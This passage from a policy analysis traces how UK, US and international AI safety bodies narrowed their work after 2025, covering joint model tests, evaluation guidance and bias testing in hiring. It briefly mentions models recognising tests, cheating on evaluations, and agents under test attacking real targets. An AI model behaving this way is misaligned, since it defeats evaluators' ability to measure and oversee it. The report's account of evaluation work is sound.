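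There is also evidence against the political explanation. An editor who wanted to please Washington would probably not have kept the chapters on the labour market and loss of control. Vance had already said that AI would never replace human beings, and Howard Lutnick had left "system autonomy" off the American centre's list. The cuts did not win American support, if that was their purpose.

No public document settles the question. A record of the "extensive consultation" would help most, because it could show who asked for a narrower report and which subjects they wanted removed. Bengio's foreword does not name the people consulted. The two stated reasons explain fairly well why the report became narrower, but less well why it dropped these six subjects. Politics could have affected that choice without any instruction, because panel members and secretariat staff knew which subjects their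 own governments no longer wanted to discuss.

### Who backed each edition

A government backs the report by nominating a member of its advisory panel, but this does not commit the government to the findings. Both editions carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily represent the views of any government.

Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members for the 2025 edition, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. All of them except the United States did so again for the 2026 edition, leaving 29 countries and three organisations. The US absence is easy to overlook because the team writes of nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that exceeds 30 only if the organisations are counted.

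The United States withdrew late from the *International AI Safety Report*. Its panel member for the first edition was Saif Khan, from the Department of Commerce under Biden. The UK government's page on the report's panel members, updated on 4 July 2025, lists Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, as the American nominee. The Trump administration therefore still had a representative about five months after Vance's speech in Paris. Bengio later confirmed that the United States had commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to put its name to the final version.

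The department did not explain why. It may have disliked the content, or the refusal may have been part of a general retreat from international agreements, though a complete retreat seems unlikely. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration later the same month and stayed in the network of institutes. It also sent a White House adviser to the July meeting where the UN panel presented its preliminary report. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the adviser spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The United States was evidently willing to take part when the subject was the benefits of AI or methods of testing it.

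Britain continued to support the report but described it differently. In January 2025, Kyle and his French counterpart Clara Chappaz wrote in their joint foreword that "safety brings trust!" A year later Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, used the word "safety" in his foreword only when naming the report, and hoped for a path on which AI "delivers security, opportunity and growth". The report kept its title but dropped half the subjects that had interested people outside the security world.

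### The network drops "safety"

The network of institutes began with the vocabulary of safety, which its members would soon abandon. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) hoped to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, which became the first chair.

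According to a NIST fact sheet, members at the launch in San Francisco discussed synthetic content, how to test models and how to assess risks. Synthetic content is AI-generated images, sound and text, which people can use for fraud, impersonation or child abuse imagery. Members agreed that risk assessments should be comprehensive and reproducible, among other qualities.

The British government announced the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, on 9 December 2025. Members had confirmed it the week before at a meeting in San Diego, held alongside a large AI research conference. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the government's announcement, attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities", which are to help the science of measurement keep pace with the technology. It also says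 the new focus reflects "long-term priorities", which makes the change sound both new and old, much as Kyle had done in February. The membership stayed the same, and Britain became the coordinator.

None of this explains why the network needed to drop the word "safety". Measurement was already one of its purposes, and AI safety institutes can do that work. The British announcement does not contain the word "risk", and presents public trust mainly as a way to get more people to use AI.

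The network probably changed its name partly because "AI Safety Institutes" no longer described all its members. Britain and the United States had already renamed their institutes, and the French body's name refers to evaluation and security. The Australian, Canadian, Korean and Singaporean bodies still call themselves AI safety institutes, but the new name was acceptable to them and suited the US government.

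Two months later, the American centre said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it takes part in the network to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promised to keep advocating for American interests there. The British institute published the same list of agreed practices but justified it by the need for trust and shared ways to understand AI systems. The network's neutral new name made it easier for each government to give its own public a different reason for taking part.

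### What the institutes tested together

The network published three joint tests under its old name. Two members published another shortly after the change.

| Published | Who took part | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | General academic knowledge, false statements, performance in different languages |
| February 2025 | Led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, with American help on the analysis | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, jailbreaking, cyberattacks |
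| July 2025 | All members except the United States | Leaks of sensitive data, fraud and cyberattacks, all involving AI agents |
| January 2026 | South Korea and Singapore only | Leaks of sensitive data by AI agents |

The network-wide tests were mainly a way to learn how to test. For the 2024 pilot, the three institutes used a Meta model and some benchmarks they knew were probably too easy to distinguish good models from very good ones. According to Singapore's AI safety institute, the aim was to learn how to run a test jointly, and the teams kept notes on the choices each of them made.

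The second exercise was much bigger. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes how experts translated questions into ten languages and produced 6,000 new prompts. A language model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades. The automatic grades looked broadly similar across languages, but the reviewers found errors in them, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi for which developers may have less training data. A government that relied on automatic grading alone could therefore believe that a model's safeguards worked equally well in every language when they did not.

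By July 2025 the institutes had moved from testing conversations to testing agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The better one behaved safely at most 57% of the time in any language, and the other at most 35%. The highest rate in the earlier test of conversations was about 99%. The two tests used different models and covered different subjects, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. The two models that served as judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient.

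In the cyber part of that exercise, the agents ran into faults in the test environment on between 13% and 40% of the tasks they failed. A better agent could have found a way around these faults, but some failures may have been due more to the test than to the model, so low scores should be interpreted with caution.

The United States was missing from the July exercise, published six weeks after Lutnick renamed the American centre and gave it new tasks. Neither the centre nor the network explained the absence. The centre was participating again by December, when it hosted the San Diego meeting.

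The network's tests had shifted towards crime and security before it changed its name. It never tested for bias, at least not under that label. But testing in many languages is close to testing fairness, because a safeguard that works in English but fails in Farsi protects only some users. This work suited governments that no longer wanted to talk about discrimination, and it has continued under the new name.

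The network has apparently not run another joint test of its own since it was renamed, so the periods before and after are difficult to compare. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the Korean and Singaporean exercise, which tested whether agents could finish ordinary office tasks without revealing private information. The exercise continued the July work on a smaller scale, and the two institutes had probably planned it before the renaming, since the paper came out only six weeks afterwards.

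### What the members could still agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of consensus that the network listed in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, explain their methods so that others can repeat the test, check their results for mistakes and state how uncertain those results are. They should also consider different languages and cultures. These are sensible rules for almost any kind of measurement, and governments are unlikely to object to them.

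Members and companies had not settled whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories of how what a test measures could lead to real-world harm. This is a fair question for a test of general mathematical skill, because comparing two models at algebra doesn't require a theory of harm. But the same ten members had agreed in San Francisco, 15 months earlier, to build a shared scientific basis for assessing risk. They now found it easier to agree on how to measure a model's abilities than on whether the measurement had to relate to a danger.

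The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July, in time for a meeting in Seoul. The document is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It covers tests that a computer can grade, mostly tests of ability, and builds on draft guidance from NIST. The American government thus influenced the text considerably, though it stayed outside Bengio's report.

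Testers often have to adjust their instructions or a model's settings to find out what the model can do. If they keep adjusting to raise the score on the final questions, that score will overstate the model's ability. The guidance therefore recommends three separate sets of questions: two to five for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, a tester might explore with 4, tune with 150 and keep 46 unseen until the end. These proportions are a starting point, and a tester with a very large supply of questions can tune on a smaller share.

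Some recommendations address problems that the joint tests had exposed. Evaluators who use a language model as a judge should compare a sample of its grades with human ones. They should also record whether a model's safeguards were on. This matters when comparing results, because both the British and the American institutes have tested models with safeguards disabled. Evaluators should look for cheating and for signs that a model has recognised the test, and should not assume that a model is unaware of being tested just because it doesn't mention it. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that this problem could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release.

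The methods that the members left out are more closely connected to the gravest risks. The guidance does not cover:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of AI agents
- "propensity" tests of how a model is likely to behave
- studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful
- judgements that need an expert in the subject

Assessing loss of control requires propensity tests, and assessing the risk from weapons requires studies of human users. A test of bias could be automated, but a study of how a model tends to treat different groups would count as a propensity test.

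The members called these methods important, referred readers to existing guidance on some of them and suggested that the network might cover them later. Starting with automatic tests makes sense for organisations that are new to evaluation and short of money. But the members warned that automation can lead testers to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they want to know. A network of ten governments faces a similar risk, because it will find it easiest to write guidance on the tests that raise the fewest political questions.

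Individual members went further in their own papers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three of them. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions instead of the model alone. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to start with the decision a test is meant to inform. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except for details that could help someone build a weapon, attack a computer system or get around safeguards. The Canadian paper appeared a few weeks after American officials told their own centre to pause its public reports.

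The network will pay particular attention to AI agents in its next guidance. Its members chose that subject in July 2026, the same month that agents being tested at OpenAI and at the British institute attacked real targets.

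## Who assessed bias and misinformation after 2025

In February 2025 Peter Kyle left work on bias to two of his department's other programmes. One, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, ended the following month. The other, a set of policies on AI assurance, got much more money, but mostly for work unrelated to bias. In the United States, the Trump administration asked companies about political slant in their models, and its main orders did not assign any public body to test those models for discrimination.

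### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

Kyle's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the challenge as a grant competition with Innovate UK, a public funding agency. Applications were open from 16 October to 13 December 2023, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). They had therefore been closed for 14 months when Kyle cited the challenge.

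The four winning projects shared a little over £465,000, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). In March 2025, the month those projects ended, the AI Security Institute opened a £5 million fund for security research. The UK government announced that each grant could be up to £200,000.

| Team | System examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Open University | Software that alerts tutors to students who may need help | Gender and disability bias, varying between modules |
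| Alan Turing Institute | FinBERT, a model that judges the tone of financial text | No significant gap between the Global North and South, but inconsistent results on real news |
| King's College London | Foresight, a model for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital | Worse predictions for patients with short medical records, and training data that under-represented women |
| Coefficient Systems | Nine large language models ranking CVs | Racial and gender bias that depended on the job |

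DSIT concluded that every project had found some bias, which is a generous reading of the FinBERT result.

Coefficient, a small company, was the only one to test general-purpose language models. For each of four jobs, it produced eight nearly identical CVs with different candidate names and asked each model 200 times to rank them. One model favoured women and Black candidates for a human resources post, but men and Asian candidates for a senior software engineer post. Averaging the results across all the jobs could have hidden some of these preferences, because opposite preferences cancel out.

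Coefficient's test was the nearest thing to a successor to the institute's test of career advice, and it showed that a small grant can pay for useful evidence. But in its account, DSIT does not name the nine models or suggest that Coefficient saw any of them before release. Coefficient published its testing toolkit, Fairground, and planned to turn it into a paid service, so further tests would depend on whether developers and recruiters wanted to buy them. DSIT published the findings in December 2025 and called them a "strong foundation for future work", but did not announce a second round.

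### The work on AI assurance

AI assurance means measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, often with an outside auditor's help. The government's main plan for it is DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025). The plan included an £11 million fund, more than 20 times the budget of the fairness challenge, for new ways to deal with "the risks posed by high-capability AI systems". DSIT said the fund's first round would open in spring 2026.

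The fund was active that July, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). It covers eight sectors and is meant to complement the AI Security Institute's work on advanced AI. The OECD files it under "Support for AI diffusion in firms" and lists no grants. A team could apply for money to test a highly capable model for discrimination, but neither DSIT nor the OECD mentions discrimination when describing the fund.

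Bias appears in the roadmap as an example of something auditors already check. DSIT considered certifying particular auditing methods, such as bias audits, for which there is already an international standard, but decided the market was not ready. Certification can be slow and expensive, and it might give the impression that experts agree on a method when they do not.

DSIT chose to build up a profession of AI auditors first. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported that the government launched a consortium for this in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for IT. The consortium's first tasks were to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need and work out what information they need from clients. This may eventually produce better bias audits, but none of these tasks involves testing a model, so they did not replace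 the measurements the institute had stopped making.

### New terms for American researchers

The American change began in early March 2025, when NIST sent a revised research agreement to members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that worked with the US institute. In the old agreement, NIST had encouraged members to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs. Smith (2025), citing Wired, reported in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST now told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members.

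Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* makes a stronger claim, that NIST told scientists to remove all references to those three subjects from their objectives. Smith's account is more specific about where the words had appeared. In either version, a university could still study discrimination on its own initiative, but the government had stopped asking for the results.

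The consortium had brought together more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "safety" from its name too, and asked existing members to sign another amendment. The group would now focus on measurement, innovation and adoption.

One of its six task groups is nevertheless called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. The group works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and looks for ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models, so that intelligence analysts can rely on these systems. NIST therefore still supports research on misinformation for intelligence analysts, ten months after the administration told it to delete the word from its public guidance.

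### The risk management framework

In July 2025, the AI Action Plan ordered the removal of references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which is voluntary guidance for all kinds of organisations that build or use AI. The framework lists "fair with their harmful biases managed" as one of the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

A year later, in August 2026, NIST still described the new version of its *AI Risk Management Framework* as "in progress" and offered readers the 2023 text. In April it had released an addition, a concept note on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which it announced on the framework's web page.

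The plan does not list bias among the subjects it tells NIST to remove. If NIST followed the order literally, it could keep the passage on fairness but might cut much of the explanation of why unfairness matters. Deleting words from voluntary guidance would not by itself cancel any test. The revision matters mainly because the US institute had left bias to this framework and other federal documents. If NIST removes bias from the framework too, developers will lose one of the main places the government had told them to look for guidance on it.

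### The order on "woke AI"

On the day the Action Plan came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

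The White House budget office turned the principles into purchasing rules on 11 December. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. New contracts must include the principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts "to the extent practicable". If a company refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The rules are not binding for national security systems, and they expire after two years unless the budget office renews them.

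Vought's OMB memo requires every company seeking a government contract to supply a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency may also request the results of bias tests if it thinks the intended use calls for them. The company runs those tests itself, and the memo does not require the agency to repeat them. Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated these requirements when it reported that companies would have to measure and disclose their models' political bias.

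Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for stronger safeguards, called the memo a good starting point but objected to this reliance on the seller. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) pointed out that an earlier procurement memo required independent evaluation of AI systems. The new memo does not require this for language models. Users also send complaints to the company, which decides whether anything is wrong.

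Her main example was Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A coalition that included her organisation had told the budget office that Grok produced conspiratorial content and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points, but agencies continued to use it. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had promised "pretty harsh" repercussions for selling the government a model that was not truthful. Hickok wrote that the administration had not imposed any by March 2026. Since xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, Grok could remain in use on the original terms until about March 2027. An independent test could show how often a model gives bad answers, which a collection of examples cannot, but the memo does not provide for one.

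The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause on AI. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that had major objections to the draft, including to its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source models (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency accepted some of the industry's changes and issued the clause on 1 October 2026, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

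By late 2026, the administration had gone further with its purchasing rules than with revising NIST's framework. The rules produced contract terms and paperwork but still left any measurement of political slant to the companies.

### One model, two tests

Vought suggests testing models with pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model for the best case for stricter gun laws, then the best case for looser ones, and compare the length, quality and warmth of the answers. If the model makes one case without objection but lectures the user about the other, it has a political slant.

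In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models for racial discrimination. They gave the models job advertisements from large American companies and asked whether to call an applicant for a first interview. The applicants were paired by education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name, with one name typical of White Americans and the other of Black Americans. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

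Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer reveal no preference, so the result depends on the others. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant gets a call, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named one does. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443. The gap in call rates is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1%.

To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers used McNemar's test:

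χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

If the model had no preference, a value above 6.6 would occur in only about one in a hundred such tests. The gap was also larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at Fortune 500 companies.

Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black-sounding names over White-sounding ones, and the other four showed no clear difference. The largest gap was 3 points, in Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. Most also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender.

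Gao and colleagues tested whether models treat job applicants differently because of their names, and their results could not show whether the models were politically biased. Llama-3.1-8B might pass the political test by writing equally good essays for and against gun control, while still treating applicants differently because of their names. GPT-5.4-mini passed the hiring test but could still refuse to write one of the essays. The federal neutrality principle would not necessarily cover bias over names, since it forbids developers to build in ideological judgements "intentionally", and a preference for certain names may be an accident of training.

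The newer gaps should interest the administration because they favor Black or female applicants over others with identical qualifications. That is discrimination, and it is arguably a better example of what officials mean by "woke AI" than a strange picture of George Washington. Testing for discrimination is one of the best ways to measure the bias officials complained about, but the government discouraged it by treating fairness research as ideological.

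These findings do not show that newer models are generally biased in one direction. Only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so the evidence for a change between generations is thin. The researchers also used a single set of instructions, demanded one-word answers and switched off step-by-step reasoning in some models, so real hiring software may behave differently. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an earlier experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés, in which leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. Its five models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one that favoured men in the later study. Since Coefficient found that preferences can reverse between two jobs, a single reassuring result is weak evidence of how a model will treat applicants elsewhere. Someone would have to repeat the tests as models and their uses change, and neither government has announced a programme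 to do that.

### Should regulators and courts do it instead?

Discrimination in hiring is already illegal in Britain and the United States, so there is a good case for leaving the assessment of hiring bias to the bodies that enforce the law. Unlike a testing institute, they can decide whether a difference in treatment is unlawful and order someone to correct it. They also see how people use a system, which matters because DSIT concluded that the right measure of fairness depends on the context. The Open University team had to choose two measures that suited its own students. Someone who tests a general-purpose model in a laboratory may not know whether it will be used to rank job applicants or mark essays.

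Courts have begun to hear bias cases. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes hiring software for nearly all Fortune 500 companies, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated. Lawmakers can also require tests. Gao and colleagues note that New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023.

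The British regulators for equality and data protection, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, advised all four teams in the fairness challenge. Both told DSIT they would keep working on AI, but neither announced its own tests.

The counterargument is that these bodies lack the AI Security Institute's access to models and technical staff. British evidence supports much of this. In September 2026, the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which described the law as patchy and found that no single body coordinates the many regulators involved. People often don't complain because they don't know that an AI system has affected them. AI developers can also pass legal responsibility to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to find the problem. The committee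 called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

Private auditors have similar difficulties even when a client is paying them. DSIT found that clients may refuse to share data or models for fear of exposing commercial secrets, and auditing firms struggle to hire people who know enough about both machine learning and law. A regulator may have the legal power to demand documents, but its staff still need to know what to ask for and how to test what they receive.

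The argument about access is weaker for models that are already on the market. Gao and colleagues, three finance researchers in Hong Kong, ran their tests through ordinary commercial services, so a British regulator could commission the same study without a special agreement with an AI company. A court can order a company such as Workday to hand over evidence about a customised product that outsiders cannot examine. But neither route lets anyone find a problem before a model is released, as the institute could.

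The institute could run paired tests alongside its other evaluations and give the results to the equality commission, which would decide whether they pointed to unlawful treatment. This would probably cost little compared with simulating an attack on a company's network.

Misinformation is harder to leave to regulators and courts, because a false statement is often legal and may have no obvious victim. The UK institute still covers part of the subject in its persuasion studies, which check whether models' claims are accurate. The US federal rule on truth-seeking also concerns accuracy, but it applies to models the government buys and relies mainly on information from the seller. The US centre tested only Chinese models for propaganda, and it had stopped publishing those results by May 2026.

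International bodies have done little of this assessment so far. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their makers to assess and monitor them. These duties could become the broadest compulsory check on hiring software, but an amendment has postponed them until at least December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The UN scientific panel's preliminary report covers human rights and information, but its members review existing research and rely on others to test the models.
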